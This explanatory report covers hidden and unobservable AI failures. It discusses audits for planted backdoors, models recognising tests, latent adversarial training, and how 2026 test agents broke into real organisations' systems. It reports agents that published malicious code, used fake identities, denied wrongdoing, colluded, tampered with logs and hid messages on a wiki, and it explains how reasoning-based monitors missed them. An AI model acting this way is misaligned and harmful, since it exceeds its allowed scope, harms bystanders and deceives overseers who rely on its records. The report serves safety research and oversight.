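Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour. If an audit with 90% recall finds nothing, that chance falls to 1.1%. With 22% recall, the average on AuditBench's hardest group, it falls only to 8%. Nobody has measured recall for behaviours that arose by accident, because that would require a collection of models known to have them. Developers who estimate the remaining chance using recall measured on planted behaviours are assuming that accidental ones are as easy to find.

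### Models that recognise a test

Audits and tests also assume that a model behaves in them as it would in use, but a model that recognises a test might behave differently. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In other work, AISI found that all the models it tested could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from real use when asked.

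A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting differently as a result. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for something closer to an effect on behaviour. An investigator examined the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. This doesn't conflict with AISI's 96%, which comes from a different test and measures something else.

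The 43% figure does not show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which is what an outsider most needs to know. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this. If awareness makes a model more careful, the audit overstates how safe the model is. Tests can also understate safety, since OpenAI has evidence that some models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in tests. The models that did better in OpenAI's test still tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI considers the test useful for comparing models even though its absolute figures are unreliable.

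One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations and has a new model continue them. For tasks that involve tools, another model imitates the tools' responses. Mistakes in the imitation can reveal to the model being tested that the setting is artificial, and OpenAI expects newer models to spot flaws that older ones missed. Developers therefore have to keep checking that test results match behaviour in live use.

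### Remedies sorted by what developers know

If a failure won't appear in testing, developers may have to prevent it without having seen it. Casper sorts the possible remedies by whether developers know what the failure would look like and whether they know how it would arise inside the model.

| | They know how it arises | They don't know how it arises |
|---|---|---|
| They know what it looks like | Full mechanistic interpretability; formal verification | Targeted latent adversarial training; tests that use the model's internals |
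| They don't know what it looks like | Partial interpretability combined with rough edits to the model | Untargeted latent adversarial training; anomaly detection; narrowing the model |

He rates the top left group as hard, the bottom right as easy and the other two as medium. The ratings concern how much developers must know before they start.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour. In its ambitious form, researchers would trace exactly how a model would come to do something bad, then alter or discard the model. They could do this without finding the input that triggers the behaviour, but they would have to understand a very large network accurately. Casper wrote in 2023 that he wouldn't be surprised if this never worked.

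**Latent adversarial training** is meant to weaken hidden behaviours even when developers can't find the inputs that trigger them. In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them, which fails if they never find the right input. In the latent version, they leave the input unchanged and disturb the model's internal activity while it runs. In the targeted form, a program searches for the disturbance that most strongly produces a specified bad behaviour, and developers then train the model to behave well despite it. Developers hope the disturbance activates the same internal mechanisms as the unknown trigger would, so that training weakens them.

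Later experiments gave this idea some support. In 2024 Casper and colleagues tested the untargeted form on image classification, text classification and text generation. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it usually improved both resistance to new kinds of attack and performance on normal inputs. Later that year Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used the targeted form to remove backdoors from language models more effectively than earlier methods had. They didn't need to know the triggers, but they did need to know what a bad answer looked like. The backdoors were also planted deliberately, so, as with audits, it is unclear whether the method would work as well on failures that arise by accident.

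Developers who know something about a model's mechanisms, but not what form a failure will take, could remove parts that seem likely to contribute to one. Researchers can edit single facts, for example so that a model places the Eiffel Tower somewhere other than Paris. Casper suggests erasing a model's knowledge of a whole field, such as biotechnology, so that it can't help anyone make a biological weapon. This is harder because knowledge of a field doesn't consist of separate facts with simple links between them.

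The last group requires neither kind of knowledge. An anomaly detector flags inputs that the model handles in an unusual way. One reader of Casper's post proposed training a second model, g, to copy the original model, f, on ordinary inputs. For each new input x, the program would measure the difference d between the two outputs and reject the answer if

d(f(x), g(x)) > t

where t is a chosen threshold. If f has a hidden behaviour that never showed on ordinary inputs, g had no chance to copy it, and the two should differ when the trigger appears. The reader then asked why anyone would keep f at all, since g alone would be cheaper and would never refuse to answer. That would be a way of narrowing the model, the other remedy in this group. The price is that g may also lose useful abilities that ordinary inputs didn't exercise. Casper accepts such losses, and regards some loss of ability as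 part of the purpose.

Calling anomaly detection "easy" is a little misleading. A low threshold will flag every unusual but harmless request. Someone then has to decide which of the flagged answers are failures, and to do that they still need to know what a failure looks like.

Another reader argued that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system can't break a stated rule, belongs with the methods that require only a description of the failure. Suppose part of a network computes 2x − y, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, so the result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the network misbehaves only when this value exceeds 1.2, it can't misbehave for any of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges. A program can calculate such bounds for a whole network without anyone understanding why the network behaves as it does. The reader pointed out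 that entrants in a recent competition had proved properties of this kind about VGG16, an image recognition network.

Casper replied that this sounded right if "understanding" means human comprehension, and called the disagreement semantic. He added that verification still works through the model's mechanisms and so remains difficult. The reader's classification is better, because the second question is about what developers know, and a proof of this kind doesn't require them to know how a failure arises. They do need to state the failure exactly. That is feasible for an image network whose label should stay the same when a few pixels change slightly, but nobody has stated exactly what counts as misleading advice.

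An audit can turn an unobservable failure into an observable one. Once an investigator has found that a model flatters one company's staff, for example, developers can write an ordinary test for that behaviour or train the model against it.

### The argument that unseen problems matter most

Casper worries most about unobservable failures because of the lack of feedback. Wentworth (2022) bases a broader argument on the same problem in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth argues that if this process is enough to make AI safe, people will probably manage it. A catastrophe is therefore most likely where the process breaks down, and researchers who want to prevent one should concentrate on those cases.

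Wentworth gives the example of a manager who rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages and gets programs that fail without any message. He thinks training on human ratings has the same effect, because it removes the problems raters notice and favours those they overlook. An experiment by Wen and colleagues later supported this view by showing that such training made wrong answers more convincing to evaluators.

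In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, gets one that works, and publishes the plans without asking whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing whether the generator produced power would not have revealed this risk. Asking an AI which questions to ask may not help either. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One adviser says the powder will explode, another says the ritual lets the enemy see distant places, and the lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right. Leaded petrol, his historical example, shows a different obstacle. It made engines run more smoothly, but its harm became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

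One commenter called the argument a false dichotomy, because trial and error can work to varying degrees. Training on human ratings may fix some problems and hide others. Suppose a model has 100 faults and raters can notice 80 of them. Training removes 70 of those and disguises the other 10. The model now has only 30 faults, but raters can't notice any of them, and the number of hidden faults has risen from 20 to 30. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the 10 disguised faults do compared with the 70 that are gone.

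Wentworth answered that companies will fix visible problems anyway, because customers complain and engineers file bug reports. Extra research on methods such as training from ratings would then matter only if ordinary commercial effort fell just short of what was needed, which he thought very unlikely. The commenter replied that there might be many such cases, and that finding specific failures early could lead to better techniques. He also noted that Wentworth had given two different reasons, that such cases are rare and that relying on trial and error will almost certainly fail. Wentworth agreed, and said he believed the second but had argued from the first because it required fewer assumptions.

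The conclusion about where to direct research therefore depends on an estimate of how well trial and error will work. The examples show that it can fail, but they don't provide that estimate. Another commenter suggested that the real danger is an irreversible catastrophe, since developers who could always try again would presumably succeed eventually. On that view, the outcome depends on how many attempts developers get and how much they learn from each.

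The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that some attempts may have to succeed the first time, but he rejects the claim that nobody can learn from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can build small models of the failures they fear and practise on them. AuditBench does this, and it showed its builders that tools which succeed on one kind of model often fail on another, a result they could act on. The remaining risk is that methods improved on planted failures won't work any better on real ones.

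A later response, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), considers whether developers could start with an AI that is roughly under control and accepts correction in familiar settings, then improve it step by step until it accepts correction everywhere. Its author takes the possibility seriously but thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

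Casper himself warned against neglecting observable failures, which can be very bad and hard to fix, and acknowledged that the AI safety community may put too much emphasis on unobservable ones. Feedback helps only if the developer collects it and acts on it. OpenAI failed to do so before its April 2025 update, which made its model more flattering.

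## Claude intrusions found months later in test records

Developers sometimes store all the evidence of a failure and never look at it. In 2026 several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had kept transcripts of the runs, including the models' actions and reasoning, but nobody there knew about the break-ins until staff searched for them.

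The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a machine on a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic uses these tests to learn what an attacker could do with a model, so it runs them without the safeguards that normally block this kind of work.

### The July review

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. On July 23, Anthropic began checking its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It identified three incidents the next day. On July 27, it notified Irregular, the company that had built the tests, and tried to contact the three affected organisations.

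Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on July 30, 2026. Staff had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found that six had led to a break-in. The earliest of the six dated from April, so it took three to four months to detect.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Each time, its reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, but it carried on. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
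- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and through one of them Claude reached a security company's database.
- In one run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise and stopped.

### Why nobody noticed

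Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines did have internet access, and neither company knew. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

Anthropic says that either company could have found the mistake by testing the internet connections beforehand, watching the logs live or reading the records more thoroughly. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the package at about its 1,400th, so an alarm on the first outside connection would have warned staff more than a thousand actions before the package was published.

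Someone who read the transcripts without checking the network might still have missed some of the break-ins. Designers of such tests often include realistic companies and websites, so a reader who believed the network was sealed could have mistaken a real company for part of the test. The Opus 4.7 transcripts would have been easier to judge, because the model's reasoning identified the target as real.

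The affected organisations could see only the traces left on their own systems. By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had detected the activity. PyPI's automated security system removed the malicious package within about an hour, but PyPI had little reason to suspect from the package that an Anthropic test had produced it.

These failures were observable to Anthropic from the start, since it could find them in its existing records without a new kind of measurement. It did not find them until months later, when OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to search those records.

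### A fourth incident and a wider search

The July review missed an older case because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one of them contained a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The break-in went undetected for six to eight months.

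In that run the model had accidentally broken its target, which made the task impossible. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* recounts that the model tried to quit eight times and couldn't. It then attacked someone else's machine. An automated check could have counted the attempts to quit without any information about the internet connection. If the check had alerted staff, they might have ended the run before the break-in.

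Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, with signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't establish the search's recall. A search with only a 60% chance of detecting each incident would still find all four about 13% of the time. Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search. The first scan would also have missed any break-in whose transcript lacked the signs it looked for.

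The result does not rule out milder incidents either. In October, Anthropic disclosed more unwanted behaviour that it had found by reading test transcripts. In one case, described in Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on random web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system flagged the tip, dated July 18, as spam, so the police had no need to investigate it. They learned where it came from only when Anthropic told them.

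METR agreed to investigate the four break-ins over an initial eight weeks. It has access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts, including those from outside the period of the incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November report on Anthropic, which is about how much AI speeds up the company's research, is separate from this investigation.

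### The UK institute's network alert

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, detected a similar failure within days. From July 25 to 28, 2026, it ran a capture-the-flag challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

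On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team received an alert that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had begun on July 25, so it went undetected for about three days.

AISI was partly lucky to get an alert. It had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected an unusual kind of traffic. If the agent had used only ordinary connections, that monitoring might not have detected anything unusual.

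People outside AISI had noticed the attack during the run. One GitHub user publicly called the code malicious, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent denied it, then replaced the harmful part with a new version and claimed to have fixed a mistake. The GitHub user could tell from the code that something was wrong, but only AISI had the transcript showing that a test agent was responsible.

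### When the agents alter the records

Hugging Face, the victim in the OpenAI case, reported the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI seems to have learned several days later that its own models were responsible, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. The models had been taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and were looking for ways to cheat.

METR and Redwood Research carried out their investigation at OpenAI's offices. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents also tried to tamper with logs. Seven percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were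 falsified.

An auditor who relies on stored transcripts therefore needs to confirm that they are genuine, for instance by comparing them with network logs the agents couldn't alter. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents. In the AISI case, the agent edited its public activity on GitHub to make it look harmless. This made the public record misleading, but AISI's own transcript still showed what had happened.

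| Incident | Failure began | How the operator found out | Operator's detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Staff collected old transcripts for METR in August | Six to eight months |
| Anthropic, earliest case in the July review | April 2026 | Staff searched old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | Three to four months |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 7, 2026 | OpenAI traced the attack to its models after Hugging Face had reported it | More than a week |
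| AISI | July 25, 2026 | A network alert led staff to the transcripts | About three days |

The delays at OpenAI and AISI may have been shorter because their agents caused more commotion, rather than because their monitoring was better. A quieter break-in at either organisation could have gone unnoticed for just as long. AISI had searched about 40,000 of its own past transcripts by early August.

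### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure (a model not acting as its developers intend). The prompt had told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude could reasonably assume the systems it reached were part of the simulation. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It also thought Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had made clear which systems were part of the exercise.

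In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, the blogger thezvi agreed that infrastructure and supervision had failed but considered the alignment failure more important. On this view, a model fails as soon as it tries to break into a target it should know is real, whether or not it succeeds.

By September Anthropic had largely accepted that position. It acknowledged that it had drawn strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them. Its new assessment found two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

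In one experiment, Anthropic took each result that Mythos 5 had received from its tools during the PyPI incident, showed it to a separate copy of the model without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear conclusion that the system was real. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the task.

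Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of its answers. By the time it published it, the figure was close to zero, although the model had received more evidence that the internet was real.

Other results partly support the operational explanation. Stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, but when the researchers added an unambiguous statement that it was dealing with a live public system, it never uploaded the package by the original route. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since. These reminders came when the model was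 already well into a harmful plan, so the experiment doesn't show how well a clear instruction at the start would have worked.

AISI's case is harder to blame on a false statement about internet access, because AISI deliberately provided that access. AISI's tests had operational faults too. In several runs, a badly configured prompt made the challenge seem unsolvable within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

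In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested AISI's case in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary that Mythos 5 had been given of its work so far, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 statements, it continued or prepared the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three runs out of 25.

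An explicit prohibition therefore made a large difference, although facts about the victim had made none. Better instructions could prevent many such attacks, but an operator can't list everyone an agent should leave alone. A model that attacks bystanders unless specifically told not to has an alignment problem, even if the instruction usually works.

Comparing models under the same conditions also helps separate the two explanations. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed AISI's incident from one point in the transcript, and that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. If the test conditions alone explained the behaviour, the other models should have attacked about as often.

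Järviniemi and colleagues also found large differences between models across 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 4.8 in 8%, while the newer Opus 5.5 never did. These rates may not reflect how the models would behave in real use, because GPT-6 Astra usually said its tool results were fabricated and Anthropic's newer models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested.

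The cause is uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. AISI had no access to the training data. Anthropic found no single root cause. It found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks didn't directly encourage such reasoning.

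Both explanations are partly right. Isolating the machines would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, and a model that stopped when it recognised a real target would have prevented most of the harm even with the connection open. But an operator who accepts only the first explanation may build a monitor that misses the next case.

### What a monitor should look for

If the failure is operational, a monitor should check for connections from the supposedly sealed machine to public addresses. Any such connection is a fault, whatever the model intended. This check is easy to run and doesn't require interpreting a transcript. It would have caught Anthropic's incidents early, but it would be useless in a test like AISI's, where agents had permission to use the internet. In that kind of test, the monitor has to judge what an agent does with the connection.

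An agent's reasoning may mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested new monitors that review transcripts after a run for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. In a related comparison reported in noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with access to its reasoning and about 50% without it.

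More evidence made that monitor worse, much as seeing an AI's reasoning and verdict made human fact-checkers less accurate when the AI was wrong. The reasoning is still worth keeping, since it showed that Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real. One monitor could judge the actions alone while another reads the reasoning, and either could alert a person if it finds a problem. Anthropic's experiment with separate copies suggests also having a model judge whether each tool result comes from a real system, without seeing the agent's interpretation.

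Monitoring actions alone would probably raise more false alarms, because a cybersecurity test consists largely of attacks the operator requested. The monitor would need a list of permitted targets, which Anthropic's prompts did not contain. It could then flag any attack on an unlisted system, and any false identity or message aimed at someone outside the test.

Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. It also said its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in AISI's case, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Both statements concern failures Anthropic already knew about.

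A model's claim that it is in a simulation shouldn't excuse its behaviour. In 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real, OpenAI found signs that models thought they were in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says nothing is real. Such evidence may become harder to obtain, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

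## Counting failures that nobody reported

Anthropic's break-ins became public because the company searched its old transcripts. If it hadn't, published counts of AI incidents for 2026 would have been lower, but its models would have been no safer. Such counts include only failures that somebody noticed and reported, which are not a random sample of all failures.

### How a failure reaches a database

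Volunteers build the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of harms involving AI, mainly by submitting news stories. It held over 600 incidents when Bajaj described it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the collection is neither complete nor representative. Almost all the stories are in English, and people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report.

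Many failures never become news at all. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a failure has to pass:

1. Detection: the harm occurs and someone can detect it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
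6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects qualified applicants over 50. They get the same letter as every other unsuccessful applicant, so few suspect anything. Someone who suspects age discrimination may blame the recruiter, not knowing that a program made the choice. By the time a lawyer asks for the scores, the employer may have deleted them. If the case settles, the agreement may forbid the applicant to discuss it. Even if a Polish newspaper covers the story, perhaps nobody submits it to an incident database.

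Small differences at each filter multiply. A failure with a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters has a 53% chance of reaching the database. Halving the chance at each filter to 45% makes the overall chance 64 times smaller, or 0.8%. The failures most likely to reach the database are sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, and their victims are individuals who speak English, have resources and complain loudly.

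Incident collections tend to miss slow harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) drew 1,331 incidents involving children from the AIID and two similar collections, and acknowledges that this method favours acute events that alarm people or lead to legal action. Every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from a child. The total is also a count of reports rather than distinct failures, because one product can generate many entries and two collections may record related events separately.

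Rankings of companies are especially easy to misread. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists Tesla first among companies whose AI systems appear in the AIID, with 39 incidents, followed by Facebook with 36. To compare their failure rates with other companies', one would need to know how many miles the cars drove and how many people used the website. Their failures may also be more likely to be reported, because journalists follow both companies closely and car crashes are hard to overlook.

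A biased collection of incidents can still prove that a kind of failure happens. *From Incidents to Insights* uses the AIID to compare similar incidents that did and did not draw a response, and makes no claims about incidents in general. The causes of a failure are harder to establish from news stories. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigators could identify causes more precisely with information that companies rarely publish, such as the instructions they gave to human raters.

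### Why a better monitor can raise the count

Suppose a company reports every failure it detects and has no false alarms. Then

reported rate = true rate × probability of detection

Suppose a company's chatbot makes 100 serious errors per million answers and its monitor detects 20% of them. The company reports 20 errors per million. The next year it cuts the true rate to 60 per million and installs a monitor that detects 60% of errors, so it reports 36 per million. The reported rate has risen by 80% while the true rate has fallen by 40%. If a company let its monitoring decay, its reported rate could fall while its true rate rose, and a regulator that punished high reported rates would encourage companies to neglect monitoring.

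Trends in public databases have the same problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, combines several series of incident counts into an index and lists the biases of each. People submit more incidents to the AIID when AI attracts public attention, but individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The two effects partly cancel, though the paper suggests that under-reporting probably dominates heavily. It also warns that figures from OpenAI and Anthropic depend on how much those companies invest in detection.

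The equation has two unknowns, so the reported rate alone reveals neither. Someone has to estimate the probability of detection separately.

### Reports on AI medical devices

Compulsory reporting removes some of the filters but not the first two. In the United States, manufacturers must report certain injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. The FDA had authorised 950 devices with AI functions by August 2024. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a 2025 study of reports on such devices, says it is unclear how well a system built for medical devices in general captures the problems of AI.

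*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers every AI-enabled device that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. Only 5.2% of them had reports of adverse events, and companies recalled 5.8%. Both rates are lower than those for devices without AI that the FDA cleared by the same route.

A low reporting rate could mean that AI devices are safer or that their failures go unnoticed. Many of these devices only analyse images and can't break inside a patient. Many are also recent and have had little time to collect reports. But their failures are also harder to notice. A cracked hip implant hurts, and the surgeon who removes it can see the crack. If a program and a radiologist both overlook a small tumour on a scan, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later, and perhaps nobody will go back to the scan.

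The recall figure suggests that reports are incomplete. Companies recalled 5.8% of the devices, but only 5.2% had a reported adverse event, so companies must have recalled at least 0.6% without one. Some faults were therefore discovered in other ways.

The reports are also coarse. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted the MAUDE reports up to August 2024 into 27 kinds of device problem. One category covers software, including AI, so a crash and a misread scan could both fall under it. For each device, the paper recorded only whether anyone had reported a given kind of problem, so a device with one such report looks the same as a device with a hundred.

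### Bajaj's 36 incidents

Bajaj tried to measure how often failures raise no alarm. She collected 36 failures of deployed systems from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings, company postmortems and the press. She classified 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert went off and someone found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

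Bajaj could collect only failures that eventually surfaced, so the 53% silent share among her 36 is not an estimate of the share among all failures. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 failures are silent, and that 1% of the silent ones and 10% of the others become public. The public record will then contain nine silent failures and ten others, a silent share of 47% when the true share is 90%. The public record can also overstate the silent share, because a company that gets an alarm may fix the fault within minutes and have nothing to publish. Bajaj acknowledges that her sample is skewed towards severe, publicly reported incidents, and thinks it undercounts failures of evaluation in particular.

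Part of the result follows from her definitions. Five of the 19 silent incidents belong to a class in which the measuring system itself has failed, and she defines that class as silent. Excluding that class, 14 of the remaining 31 incidents, or 45%, are silent.

The sample also includes Horizon, the accounting software that the UK Post Office used from 1999. Its errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. The Post Office's checks did not reveal the errors, because it assumed the software's figures were correct and took a shortfall in the accounts as evidence against the sub-postmaster. But Horizon was conventional software, not machine learning, so it does not belong in a failure rate for AI. If Bajaj counted it as silent, removing it leaves 18 silent failures out of 35, or 51%.

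Her paper gives two definitions of "silent". The stricter one also requires the failure to have taken weeks or months to surface. She can't have applied it consistently, because the median detection delay over the 36 incidents was 72 hours, which means at least half of them were detected within three days.

A second engineer sorted 20 of the incidents into Bajaj's classes and agreed with her on every one, but this check covered only the type of failure, not whether it was silent. With only 36 incidents, the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 68%, even if they were a random sample. The collection does show that failures serious enough to reach a court or regulator often got past whatever monitoring was in place.

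### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is meant to make companies look for failures as well as report them. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, lending and medical devices, to collect data on how they perform in use. *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, published by Mondaq, summarises a guide from Spain's AI regulator that recommends performance indicators, logs, automatic alerts and regular tests of accuracy.

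Article 73 requires the same providers to report serious incidents. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Indirect harm also counts. According to another law firm, Latham & Watkins (2025), examples in the Commission's draft guidance include a wrong medical analysis and the denial of a loan.

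The deadlines for reporting a serious incident under Article 73 of the EU AI Act begin only when the provider becomes aware of a potentially serious incident and finds that its system caused it, or probably did, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The provider then has up to 15 days in general, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first.

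The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns. It can work that way for harm that someone connects with an AI system. But if a program misses a case of sepsis and the doctors never diagnose it, the provider has nothing to report.

Some failures also have no single cause. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft guidance assumes one system behind each incident. It cites the German fuel market, where pricing programs reacted to one another and prices rose without agreement between sellers. Each provider could examine its own program, find it working as designed and see no reason to report.

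### Which European duties apply in December 2026

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, lists the duties to monitor and report as in force since August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, does not change those dates, but it postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems that reach the market before then will stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly. On a plain reading, Article 73 is in force, but no provider has to file a report under it yet.

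The postponed part of the Act also requires hospitals, banks and other deployers to tell the provider about serious incidents, and requires high-risk systems to be able to keep logs. Deployers are often the first who could notice a failure, and they would need the logs as evidence. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, did not change. It requires their providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, "without undue delay". According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a code of practice that OpenAI has signed allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine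 these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of these deadlines clearly applied to the wiki case, because nobody had shown any measurable harm. For two months, OpenAI's agents occupied a disused German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the activity. OpenAI did file a report, but the Commission would not say when it had arrived.

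The duty to report is also uncertain for tests before release. The think tank cep notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU AI Act excludes research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the Act applies when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future.

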